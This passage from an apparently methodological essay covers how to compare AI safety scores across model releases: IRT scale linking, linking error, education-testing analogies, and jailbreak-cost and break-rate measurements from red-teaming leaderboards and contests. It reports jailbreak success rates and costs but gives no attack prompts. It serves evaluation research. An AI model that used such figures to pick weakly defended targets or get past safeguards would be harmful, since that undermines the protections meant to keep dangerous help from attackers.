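All four prompts look easier on the new scale because its zero is the average of a stricter group of models. The formulas give A = 1.55/1.29 = 1.2 and B = 0.4 − 1.2 × (−0.5) = 1.0. On the old scale, the successor's θ is 1.2 × 0.9 + 1.0, or about 2.1. The successor is 0.9 units stricter than its predecessor, although it appeared 0.3 units less strict before the scales were linked.

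The mean/sigma method gives every anchor the same weight, however poorly the data determine its difficulty. Suppose hardly any of the newer models failed the blunt request, and the software put its difficulty at −4.0 instead of −2.0. That one bad estimate would make A 0.72 and B 1.12, and would lower the successor's converted θ to about 1.8, removing a third of the gain.

### The Stocking–Lord method

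In 1983 Martha Stocking and Frederic Lord published a method that matches predicted responses instead of difficulties. For any value of θ, the evaluator adds up the probabilities of a safe response on all the anchors, which gives the expected number of passes. The old parameters give one such curve and the converted new parameters give another. A computer then looks for the A and B that minimise the squared gap between the curves, added up over a range of θ:

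Σ_θ [Σ_j P(θ; a_old,j, b_old,j) − Σ_j P(θ; a_new,j/A, A·b_new,j + B)]².

Here j runs over the anchors and P is the two-parameter formula.

In the example, the wrong difficulty for the blunt request now has little effect, because a strict model nearly always passes that prompt whether b is −2 or −4. If all four anchors have a discrimination of 1 on the old scale and 1.2 on the new one, matching the curves between θ = −1 and θ = 3 puts the successor back at about 2.1. The method also uses the discriminations, which mean/sigma ignores.

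Neither method helps if most of the anchors have become easier only for the newer models, for instance because developers trained on them. This is a practical worry. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) checked ten capability benchmarks that it used as anchors, and one of its tests flagged six of the nine with enough data.

### Linking error

A different set of four prompts would have given a different A and B. Linking error is the uncertainty that comes from this choice. After the conversion, each anchor still has a small shift, the gap between its old difficulty and its converted new one, as in the last column of the table. If the shifts are independent of one another,

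linking error ≈ (standard deviation of the shifts)/√(number of anchors).

With a standard deviation of 0.6 logits and 20 anchors, this is 0.6/√20, or about 0.13 logits. For a prompt that a model passes half the time, 0.13 logits is a little over 3 percentage points. The formula is approximate, partly because it omits the uncertainty in A.

Testing the models on more prompts doesn't reduce linking error unless the extra prompts are anchors. Suppose a company measures a gain of 0.2 logits between two releases, using so many prompts that the ordinary standard error is only 0.05. The gain is four standard errors if linking error is ignored. Including a linking error of 0.13 raises the standard error to √(0.05² + 0.13²) = 0.14, so the gain is 1.4 standard errors and could easily be chance. Halving the linking error would take 80 anchors instead of 20.

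The formula measures only how much the anchors disagree. If the company also changed the system prompt for the second test, and this made every anchor 0.3 logits easier, the estimated linking error would be zero because all the anchors shifted by the same amount. Yet the conversion would count the whole 0.3 as an improvement in the new model. American education officials had a similar problem in 1986, but in the opposite direction.

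### The 1986 reading scores

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American pupils to follow their attainment over time. From 1984 to 1986, its reading scores fell steeply for 9- and 17-year-olds and rose slightly for 13-year-olds. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reported that these were apparently the first such abnormal results in the programme's 18 years, and officials held them back for months.

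*The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) reports an investigation for the Educational Testing Service, which ran the assessment. The investigators ruled out mistakes in sampling, scaling and quality control. They could not rule out changes in the assessment itself, and they could not measure the effect of those changes from the existing data.

None of the changes seemed drastic. Messick (1985) had described some of them in advance in *The 1986 NAEP Design*, including new definitions of which ages were eligible and a move to test all three age groups in the spring instead of at three points in the school year. A panel of experts appointed by the Education Department found that pupils had taken the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year than the 1984 one and had answered more background questions. Rothman (1988) reported in *NAEP’s ‘Anomaly’ Blamed on Changes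 In Test’s Design* that the panel blamed the test's design and administration, but one member, Jeanne Chall of Harvard, argued that the declines were real and pointed to the move away from phonics in the early grades. The chairman, Edward Haertel, replied that curriculum changes "just don't happen that fast".

To settle the question, in 1988 NAEP gave some pupils the 1984 version of the test and others the 1986 version. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) concluded in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* that reading had declined only slightly by 1986 and had recovered by 1988. Rothman (1990) reported in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* that the team thought most of the apparent fall probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. They conceded that the results were "not fully understood", and NAEP again left the 1986 scores out of its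 trend report. Zwick (1992) later attributed the fall partly to changes in the order and context of the questions.

The team advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure". They also recommended counting a new question towards long-term trends only after NAEP had used it in two consecutive assessments.

Keeping the wording of the anchor questions unchanged in 1986 was not enough to make them the same items. Question order should not affect a model that gets each prompt in a fresh conversation, but other parts of the context do. Röttger and colleagues found that changing the system prompt alone changed how often Llama 2 refused harmless questions. An anchor for a refusal test therefore has to include the system prompt, length limit and grader as well as the prompt.

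AI evaluators also can't rely on Haertel's argument. NAEP's staff became suspicious because pupils' reading ability across a whole country rarely changes much in two years. But a developer can change a model's refusals sharply from one release to the next, so a false jump in a safety score may look plausible. Evaluators would have to run both versions of the test on the same models routinely, not just when a result surprises them.

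### Linking error in PISA

The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, gives pupils different questions depending on how well they are doing and uses a statistical model to place them all on a common scale. PISA also includes linking error when it reports trends, because each round brings some changes in content, framework or delivery, according to the Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2025*.

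PISA used to estimate this error from shifts in item difficulty, much like the formula above, but Robitzsch and Lüdtke note that the method changed in 2015. The OECD's *Comparing reading, mathematics and science performance across PISA cycles* describes the newer method, in which analysts rescale an earlier round's data and compare each country's new average with the one the OECD originally published. If the averages move a lot, the link between the rounds is imprecise.

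Linking error affects comparisons between PISA rounds but not comparisons within a round. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* reports that average reading scores fell by about 14 points from 2022, and that girls outscored boys by 30 points. The standard error of the fall has to include linking error. The standard error of the gap does not, because girls and boys took the test in the same round, so any error in placing the whole scale shifts both averages equally and cancels out.

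The same distinction applies to system cards. When OpenAI runs GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on the same conversations with the same grader, the difference between their scores contains no linking error. Linking error arises when someone combines comparisons from several cards into a trend, such as one from o3 to GPT-5.5.

Two tests can have a small linking error and still measure different things. The OECD warns in its notes on PISA 2022 that a new framework can shift the emphasis of the test, so the change in mathematics scores since 2018 reflects more than pupils' mastery of the common items. A developer changes its framework in the same way when it rewrites its content policy and then writes new prompts to match.

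### Attempts to link AI benchmarks

Federiakin studied two versions of the Hugging Face Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. The first had results for 3,792 models on six benchmarks. The organisers replaced these with six harder ones when models began to reach the ceiling, and he had results for 1,543 models on the new set. He proposed linking the two versions by using tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied problems, as anchors, but did not do so. His list of benchmarks in the first version does not include BIG-Bench, so someone would probably have to run older models on those tasks first.

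His results also raise doubts about whether the two versions share a scale. He fitted a single general ability to each version and measured the misfit with RMSEA, a standard statistic that should be below 0.08. It was 0.30 for the first version, and 0.13 or 0.09 for the second, depending on whether he corrected the scores for guessing. He got an acceptable fit on the second only after allowing some benchmarks to be related in ways that general ability did not explain. The single-ability model therefore fits one version worse than the other, and this difference would affect any conversion between them.

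Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, linked sets of items through common models. They used five capability benchmarks with results from more than 3,000 models in all. Fitting all of a benchmark's items at once would have taken too much computing, so they divided the items into subsets of at least 100 and calibrated each subset separately. Because every model in the calibration had answered every item, they could link the subsets with mean/sigma conversions.

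Conditions were close to ideal, because the subsets came from the same benchmark and the same models had answered all of them. The study therefore shows that the arithmetic works on a large scale, but not that a link would hold between tests written years apart. The team found that their item parameters carried over reasonably well to newer models. They had discarded items that more than 95% of models answered correctly, because such items barely distinguish between models. On many refusal benchmarks, that rule would remove most of the blunt requests.

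Ho and colleagues used joint calibration. They collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which fills only about a fifth of the table, and dropped any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Their equation has the form of the two-parameter model but applies to whole benchmarks instead of single items:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)).

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, α_b is the slope, and σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Setting the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark to 0 and its slope to 1 fixes the zero and the unit of the scale.

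On the resulting scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The most capable models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. No single benchmark could have shown this trend, because early models would have scored near zero on the hard tests and recent ones near 100% on the easy tests.

The scale is weakest for the newest benchmarks. Few models do well on them, so the data lie on the flat part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates their difficulty. If nearly every model passed a refusal benchmark, the data would lie on the flat part at the other end of the curve, and the method would underestimate the benchmark's difficulty.

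They also accept that one number cannot capture everything a model can do. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Hofmann and colleagues got worse results with a single scale for six benchmarks than with a separate scale for each. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) relaxes some assumptions by fitting a flexible rising curve to each benchmark and using the benchmarks' descriptions to adjust for overlap in content. Its main statistical model still ranks all the AI models in one order, with an optional correction for particular tasks.

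The research group Epoch AI maintains the scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes the index as setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and placing other models relative to these two. Where a model has several results on one benchmark, for example at different levels of reasoning effort, the index uses the highest. This makes sense for measuring the best a model can do. In a safety index, the same rule would hide the settings in which a model fails, so the evaluator would have to use the worst result or the result for the settings that users get.

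### How many common models a link needs

Costa tested links between old and new versions of two capability benchmarks. One was the Time Horizon measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. The other was MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which he linked to its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. For each benchmark, he fitted a straight line from old scores to new ones for the models with results on both versions, using logarithms for the time horizons and logits for MMLU. A slope of 1 means the new version only shifts every score by a constant, while any other slope means it also stretches or shrinks the differences between models.

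| Link | Common models | Slope (95% interval) | Chance of detecting a departure from 1 of the size observed | Common models needed to detect a 10% departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time Horizon 1.0 to 1.1 | 7 | 1.206 (1.021–1.390) | 63% | 31 |
| MMLU to MMLU-Pro | 6 | 0.976 (0.793–1.159) | 6% | 23 |

The new version of Time Horizon stretched the scale. If one model's horizon was twice another's on the old version, the line predicts it will be about 2.3 times as long on the new one. Someone who joined the two series without adjusting for this would mistake part of the stretch for faster progress. The estimated slope depends on very few models, though. When Costa left out one model at a time, it ranged from 1.126 to 1.275.

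The MMLU slope is close to 1 in logits, but that is weak evidence that the new version only shifts the scores. With six or seven common models, Costa had an 80% chance of detecting a departure from 1 only if it was about 25% or larger. In plain percentages the slope is 1.312, so a gap of 10 points on the old test becomes a gap of about 13 on the new one. MMLU-Pro has different questions, more answer options and heavier demands on reasoning, so Costa presents the comparison as a stress test rather than as equating.

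His method does not account for error in the old scores. Random error in those scores tends to pull a slope towards zero, so the true stretch between the two Time Horizon versions may be larger than 1.206. The projections of 23 and 31 models also depend on future common models being as noisy and as widely spread as those he had. Choosing models across the whole range of old scores could reduce the number considerably.

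By this standard, the four models in OpenAI's latest table would make a weak link to its next set of conversations, and their scores are close together in most categories. Running each model on thousands more conversations would make its scores more precise, but the link would still depend on only four models. Keeping old prompts as anchors only partly solves this problem, because estimating each prompt's difficulty also requires responses from many models.

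Costa suggests a "sentinel panel" of open-weight models that evaluators retest on every new version of the benchmark, which would help with both problems. The models' files do not change, and a developer could run dozens of them on its private prompts without publishing the prompts. For refusals, the panel would have to include lax models as well as strict ones, or it would provide little information about most of the scale.

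## The case for measuring attack effort or settling validity first

A person who wants harmful help can respond to a refusal by rewording the request, switching to another model, or copying a method that worked for someone else. Several outside testers therefore measure the money, time or number of attempts it takes to get past a model's safeguards, meaning its training to refuse and any filters and monitors around it. Other researchers object that evaluators can't compare two results, whether pass rates, scores on linked scales or measures of attack effort, until they have settled what those results measure.

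### The price of a break

FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, complains in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that each company reports on its safeguards in its own way, mostly by comparing a new model with the previous one. A model can beat a weak predecessor and still be easy to break. To compare models across companies, FAR.AI chose to measure the cost of finding a reliable jailbreak.

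*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models under identical conditions in July 2026. It defines a jailbreak as universal if the jailbreak succeeds on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. The researchers tried 1,000 candidate jailbreaks assembled at random and 500 assembled with expert guidance.

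| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided candidates | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The costs differ by more than a hundredfold, and they assume a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's own tools. FAR.AI calls the leaderboard a floor because other attacks may succeed against a model that resisted these.

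Gray Swan, an AI security company, reports a rate per attempt instead. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists the chance that each of 54 models breaks on a single attempt when an attacker seeks help with chemical or biological weapons. The company keeps its test items private so they stay out of training data. On the chemical test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke 1.4% of the time and Google's Gemini 4 Neon 5.7%.

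As harmless response rates these would be 98.6% and 94.3%, which look much alike. They look less alike to an attacker who keeps trying. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one break in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ:

| Attempts | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 5.7% |
| 10 | 13% | 44% |
| 50 | 51% | 95% |
| 200 | 94% | nearly 100% |

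Real attempts don't all have the same chance of success, so a rate per attempt is not enough to work out the effort an attack takes unless the tester also publishes how the rate varies between requests. Suppose two models each break on 2% of attempts overall. The first breaks 2% of the time on every request. The second breaks 20% of the time on one request in ten and never on the others. After 50 attempts at each request, an attacker has broken the first model on about 64% of the requests and the second on about 10%.

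The UK government's AI Security Institute times how long its experts take to jailbreak models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024–2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first and more than 7 hours in the second. The government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presented this as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations".

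Two timings are weak evidence for this claim. If breaks turn up at random, at a steady rate for each system, one timing is a poor guide to the average, and the 95% interval for the true ratio runs from about 1 to about 1,600. The improvement also looks less general because the Institute saw much less progress for some companies' systems, for misuse outside biology, and for open-weight models, whose users can disable safeguards. Comparing a different pair of systems could have shown a much smaller improvement, or a negligible one.

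### Effort has no fixed ceiling

Attack effort has no upper limit, so it can still distinguish between models whose pass rates are close to 100%. If a developer reduces breaks from one attempt in 1,000 to one in 10,000, the harmless response rate rises from 99.9% to 99.99%, which few readers would notice in a table, but the average number of attempts needed rises tenfold. This is the best argument for measuring effort now that the strongest models pass nearly every ordinary refusal test.

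In practice, the tester's budget still limits what a test can measure. Timm and colleagues also tested two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found no universal jailbreak in either. Their results therefore can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to break than Opus 4.8, just as an easy benchmark can't rank two models that both get perfect scores.

The $14,000 for the unbroken models is only a lower bound, and it depends on how many candidates the testers tried. With no successes in 1,000 tries, the usual 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 0.3%. With none in 2,000, the limit would be 0.15%, and the lower bound on the cost would roughly double to $28,000 even though the model was the same. Readers comparing bounds between editions of the leaderboard would therefore need to know how many candidates each edition tried.

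More skilled testers can extend the range. The UK AI Security Institute reported that its experts had found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, in work covering models released up to October 2025. But experts' time is expensive, and different experts would have taken different amounts of time to find the jailbreaks.

### Attackers change too

The effort needed to break a model depends on who is attacking. In FAR.AI's test, expert guidance raised the share of candidate attacks that worked from 6% to 77% for Grok 4.5 and from 2% to 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and produced 157,308 breaks. Only 1,179 of them, about a quarter, succeeded at least once, averaging 133 breaks each. If a few hundred of the best attackers had not taken part, every model might have looked safer.

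All the models in one contest face the same group of attackers, so their ranking is reasonably fair. Break rates ranged from 0.3% per attempt for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The next contest will have a different group of attackers, and prize money may affect who joins. The relaunched Gray Swan contest offered $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

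The effort needed to break a model also changes as attacks become known and companies fix them. The Institute's 10-minute break used a publicly known vulnerability, which somebody had presumably spent longer finding. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, note that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. A published measurement of effort can therefore be out of date within weeks, even under the same model name.

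Effort measures need anchors for the same reason exams do. Suppose breaking this year's model costs $1,000 and breaking its successor next year costs the same, so the series is flat. If next year's testers also attack the old model with their new tools and break it for $100, the successor is ten times as costly to break as its predecessor. FAR.AI did this on a small scale by testing Grok 4.3 alongside Grok 4.5. Frozen open-weight models of the kind Costa recommends for linking benchmarks could serve as anchors over many years, though they would be informative only if they were hard enough to break.

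The flat series is also correct, and it is the one to use for estimating what a terrorist would have to pay to get past safeguards next year, which is still $1,000. The anchored comparison is the right one for a developer's claim that its new model has better safeguards than the last. Safeguards can improve while the price stays flat, since attackers may improve just as fast.

### Attack strength as difficulty

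IRT can already account for the attacker by treating the attack as part of the item, so that a stronger attack means a more difficult item (a higher b). If all attacks have the same discrimination, two models differ by the same number of logits under every attack, because b cancels out when one model's θ − b is subtracted from the other's. A tester could then change attackers between releases and still recover the difference in θ, as long as anchors put the attackers on a common scale.

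The FAR.AI figures allow a rough check of this prediction, as does Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, a security vendor's test that measured failure rates in single messages and in longer conversations. The logits in this table are calculated from both sets of published results.

| Test | Less robust model | More robust model | Gap in percentage points | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI, random candidates | Grok 4.5: 6.3% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 1.8% | 4.5 | 1.3 |
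| FAR.AI, expert-guided candidates | Grok 4.5: 77.0% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 46.2% | 30.8 | 1.4 |
| Cisco, single messages | GPT-5.4: 2.74% | Claude Opus 4.5: 2.19% | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Cisco, conversations | GPT-5.4: 24.68% | Claude Opus 4.5: 11.16% | 13.5 | 1.0 |

In FAR.AI's test, the gap in percentage points grew nearly sevenfold when experts guided the attacks instead of choosing them at random, but the gap in logits hardly changed. IRT predicts this pattern, but only 18 random attacks on Gemini succeeded, so the logit gap for random attacks could easily be half a logit larger or smaller. Timm and colleagues also found a rank correlation of 0.93 between random and expert-guided success rates across models and domains. They concluded that the experts were exploiting the same weak points more effectively.

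Cisco's results don't fit so well. The two models nearly tied on single messages but were a full logit apart in conversations. Conversations may discriminate better between strict and lax models, or holding out over several turns may be a separate trait, but two models are too few to tell. Either way, no conversion based on the single-message scores alone would have predicted the gap in conversations, so a tester who cares how well models hold out over several turns has to measure that directly.

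IRT can also help check that the target has stayed the same. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that their IRT models can detect when a company has changed the model behind a service. This would be useful for effort measures, since a fix introduced between two tests could otherwise be mistaken for a difference between attackers.

Someone who holds the effort view would accept a safety trend if attackers of fixed skill and budget needed more money or time to break each new release in every domain that matters. In expert-guided testing, Grok 4.5 had none of the ten universal jailbreaks for biology that testers had found in Grok 4.3. In the other four domains, it had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more. By this standard, Grok's biological safeguards improved but the model as a whole did not, because an attacker can choose which domain to attack. FAR.AI applies the same reasoning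 to the whole industry, since someone refused by one company's model can try another's.

Attack effort doesn't measure what the attacker gains by succeeding. The Institute warns that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the Institute's timings don't account for whether the information is accurate or a novice could use it. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed rating jailbreaks by how much capability they give an attacker and how widely they apply, as well as by how easy they are to use. A cheap jailbreak that yields wrong answers would rank low on capability, but FAR.AI's dollar figure would make it look serious.

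### Settling what a score measures

Researchers who want to settle validity first are mainly concerned with this gap between a score and the harm it stands for. Their central term is construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines as how well a benchmark score supports claims about what it is meant to measure. A test of "harmlessness" has construct validity if a higher score is evidence that a model is more harmless.

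Bean and colleagues' team of 29 reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, with harmlessness given as an example. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. When two reviewers read the same article, they agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate.

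Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They found that 81% tested only for risks their designers had already defined, and 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels.

A trend in failure rates can be misleading if the severity of the failures also changes. Suppose an old model fails 10 prompts in 1,000 by writing mild insults, and a new one fails 5 by giving working instructions for a weapon. The failure rate has halved, but few people would call the new model safer. Yu and colleagues also recommend combining failure rates with estimates of how often people make such requests in real use. In their illustration, systems with similar benchmark scores differed about tenfold in implied risk.

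Adding prompts doesn't solve these problems. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that reliability is necessary but not enough, since a benchmark can return the same score every time while covering too little of what it is supposed to measure.

### Conditions for comparing attack success rates

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give two conditions for meaningfully comparing attack success rates. They treat each published rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as a survival rate in a medical trial estimates survival in a wider population of patients. The first condition, conceptual coherence, is that comparing the underlying probabilities would make sense even if evaluators knew them exactly. The second, measurement validity, is that the published rates estimate those probabilities accurately.

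For a comparison of two releases, this amounts to the following:

- Evaluators have written down what counts as a harmful response, and apply the same definition to both models.
- The requests come from the same population for both models, and fulfilling them really would be harmful under that definition.
- Both models face the same attack budget and conditions, and any difference in settings is part of what the comparison is about.
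- The same rule turns responses into a score, for example one response per request or the worst of ten.
- The grader makes each kind of error equally often on both models, or evaluators correct for the difference.

The fourth item can decide the result. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported a success rate of 89% for a new attack method and 31% for an older one. The new method had 392 tries at each request and counted as successful if any of them produced a harmful response, while the older one had a single try. If a model has only a 1% chance of responding harmfully on each try, it has a 98% chance of doing so at least once in 392 tries. They liken comparing the two success rates to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

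The rule for counting successes can change a score substantially on its own. An earlier study recorded a 31% success rate for a version of Llama 2 on 160 plain requests, with one response to each. Chouldechova and colleagues ran the same requests, counted a request as a success if any of its 50 responses was harmful, and got 83%. The grader and settings also differed, so the comparison is not exact, but most of the gap probably comes from the 49 extra responses.

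The 160 requests also fail the second item on the list. The designers meant each request to violate the usage policy of a major AI company, but one is only about how the paid subscription model of adult websites works. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten requests about political activities, fulfilling one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and fulfilling the other two clearly would not. A new model that answered more of the requests that don't clearly violate a policy would be more useful but get a worse safety score.

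On the last item, they give an example in which two models each respond harmfully half the time and a grader is right about 80% of the responses from each. The grader undercounts harmful responses for one model and overcounts them for the other, so it reports rates of 46% and 60%. Equal overall grader accuracy is therefore not enough to make the models' scores comparable.

One weakness of this approach is that it can produce a long list of doubts without showing how large each one is. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) objects that Chouldechova and colleagues diagnose the problem without quantifying the gap in the evidence or identifying where more data would close it. For some doubts, simple reasoning shows whether more data would help. Testing more requests would narrow the uncertainty from sampling, but it would not make results from one try per request comparable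 with results from 392. Settling validity first could also take indefinitely. If people still disagree about what harmlessness means in ten years, somebody will already have had to decide whether dozens of new models were fit for release.

Chouldechova and colleagues ask evaluators only to state which meaning of safety they are using, though, not to agree on one. They exempt testing that aims only to discover failures, where a single harmful response is a useful finding whatever the rate. Anthropic concedes that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", even though it compares its own releases by pass rates.

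### What IRT adds to the validity argument

Proponents of linking can accept nearly all of this. Linking can't make a conceptually incoherent comparison valid, and a good statistical fit doesn't show what θ means. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine defining an undesirable response as one that contains the word "hibiscus". Models probably differ in how readily they write about flowers, so such items could have well-behaved difficulties and yield a precise θ, but the scale wouldn't measure safety.

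IRT supplies part of the evidence that the validity researchers ask for. Bean and colleagues want to know whether a test's results correlate with those of tests for similar things, and only with those. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues examined this across eight benchmarks and found three factors, only one of which was refusal strictness. An IRT analysis also flags any request that strict models fail more often than lax ones, and reading such a request may show that it is harmless. The analysis can't detect a flaw that all the items share, because no item then stands out.

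Response-level data can also correct some mismatches in scoring rules. If evaluators know the chance of a harmful response to each request, they can calculate the score for one, ten or 392 tries and compare both models at the same number. An average over all requests isn't enough, as shown by the example of two invented models that each broke on 2% of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues say such corrections are often infeasible after the fact because researchers have not logged their results in enough detail.

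The two sides agree most about revised tests. Bean and colleagues advise designers who adapt an existing benchmark to document what changed and to compare results on the new and original versions. The common-model design also requires running the same models on both versions. A validity researcher would use the comparison to see how the revision affected what the score means, and an IRT analyst would use it to calculate a conversion between the two versions' scores.

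The validity researchers would accept a plain pass rate, a linked θ or a measure of attack effort as evidence of a trend, provided that it met the conditions above at every release and the claim went no further than the measurement. The claim "GPT-5.5 breaks the harassment policy less often than GPT-5.4 on these conversations" comes close to meeting this standard, since OpenAI used the same conversations and grader for both models. It would still need evidence that the grader's errors were similar for the two. The claim "GPT-5.5 is safer than GPT-5.4" would need much more, including severity ratings and some evidence that lower failure rates on the test go with less harm in actual use.

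## What scores near 100% or 0% can show

A fair comparison of two releases can still fail to tell them apart if both respond safely to almost every prompt. Suppose an old model responds safely to 99.0% of 1,000 harmful prompts and its successor to 99.5%. Failures fall from 10 to 5, which halves the failure rate, but two equally strict models would differ by five or more failures about one time in five.

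The standard error of the difference is √(0.99 × 0.01/1,000 + 0.995 × 0.005/1,000), or 0.39 percentage points. The gap of 0.5 points is 1.3 standard errors, short of the usual significance threshold of 1.96. This calculation treats the two sets of responses as independent, although both models answered the same prompts. A paired test, which counts only the prompts on which the models differ, gives a p-value between 0.06 and 0.30, depending on how many of the new model's five failures are on prompts that the old model also failed. A few grading errors could also produce a gap of this size.

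A company would need about 4,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, which is a gain of 0.7 logits. The same gain from 50% would raise the score to 67%, and about 130 prompts per model would be enough to detect it.

### Fisher information

Fisher information measures how precisely a response pins down θ. For one item in the two-parameter model, it is

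I(θ) = a²P(1 − P),

where P is the model's probability of a safe response. The information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of θ is roughly

SE(θ) = 1/√(Σ aⱼ²Pⱼ(1 − Pⱼ)).

P(1 − P) peaks at 0.25 when P is 50% and falls towards zero as P approaches 0% or 100%, where an evaluator learns almost nothing from a response because it was nearly certain beforehand. The table shows this for Rasch items, which all have a = 1.

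| Chance of a safe response | Information per item | Standard error of θ with 100 items | Items needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.2 logits | 100 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.33 logits | about 280 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 1.0 logits | about 2,500 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 3.2 logits | about 25,000 |

The formula is unreliable when it predicts only one or two failures. A model with a 99% chance of passing each of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of passing them all. The maximum-likelihood estimate of θ is then infinite, because a higher θ always makes a perfect score more likely. To get a finite estimate, the analyst must add a prior, an assumption about which values of θ are plausible before seeing any responses.

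Items with high discrimination (a) help only for models whose θ is near the item's difficulty (b). When θ equals b, an item with a = 2 gives four times as much information as one with a = 1. For a model two units above b, the item with a = 2 gives less information than the other (0.07 against 0.10), because its steeper curve has flattened by that point.

The pass rate itself is quite precise near the ceiling. On 1,000 prompts, its standard error is 1.6 percentage points at 50% but only 0.3 points at 99%. A company can therefore use a saturated test to show that its model fails fewer than 2% of prompts like these. Such a test can't show much improvement, but it can reveal a regression, as when OpenAI's score on extremism fell from 100% to 92.5%.

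### Saturation in Stanford's database

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Measurement Data Bank* collects 92.1 million individual responses behind published scores from 270 benchmarks. It lists HarmBench and XSTest as saturated. For each of the two, it also includes an analysis in which the lab fitted a Rasch model to 80% of the responses and predicted the rest.

The fit predicts results well, giving a randomly chosen pass a higher probability of passing than a randomly chosen failure 92% of the time on HarmBench (Mazeika and colleagues) and 90% of the time on XSTest (Röttger and colleagues). But a fit can do well on this measure just by separating lax models from strict ones and hard prompts from easy ones, so these figures are weak evidence that either benchmark can separate the strictest of the 81 models from one another. One model answered all 400 HarmBench prompts the same way, so its θ has no finite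 estimate.

Whether a benchmark counts as saturated seems to depend on which models are tested. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MMLU* entry lists the benchmark as not saturated, even though evaluators have moved on to a harder successor. The entry uses 150 models from an early leaderboard of open models, and testing current models might well change the label.

Blunt requests can be too easy even for old models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Do-Not-Answer* entry covers 938 prompts and six early models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. Depending on the model, 0.3% to 9.1% of responses were harmful. The six models gave fewer than 200 harmful responses in total, so at least 740 prompts drew none and don't help rank the models. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude, at 1.5% and 1.7%, differed by about two harmful responses.

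(Anyone who downloads these data should check the labels first. The lab codes a harmful response as 1, and its ranking by average score puts ChatGLM2, which gave the most harmful responses, at the top. An IRT model fitted to the raw labels would produce a scale of laxness.)

### Can IRT separate the safest models?

According to Spagliardi and colleagues, θ still distinguishes models whose plain scores have bunched near 100%. They also show that a well-chosen subset of prompts can reproduce a full benchmark's ranking at much lower cost. The evidence for these savings is much stronger than the evidence that θ can distinguish models with scores near 100%.

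Responses to four of the benchmarks came from HELM Safety. For the other two, SafetyBench and WMDP, 29 models were run for about $100. A response counted as safe only if it got the grader's highest safety category. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, so a model passes an item by not knowing the answer.

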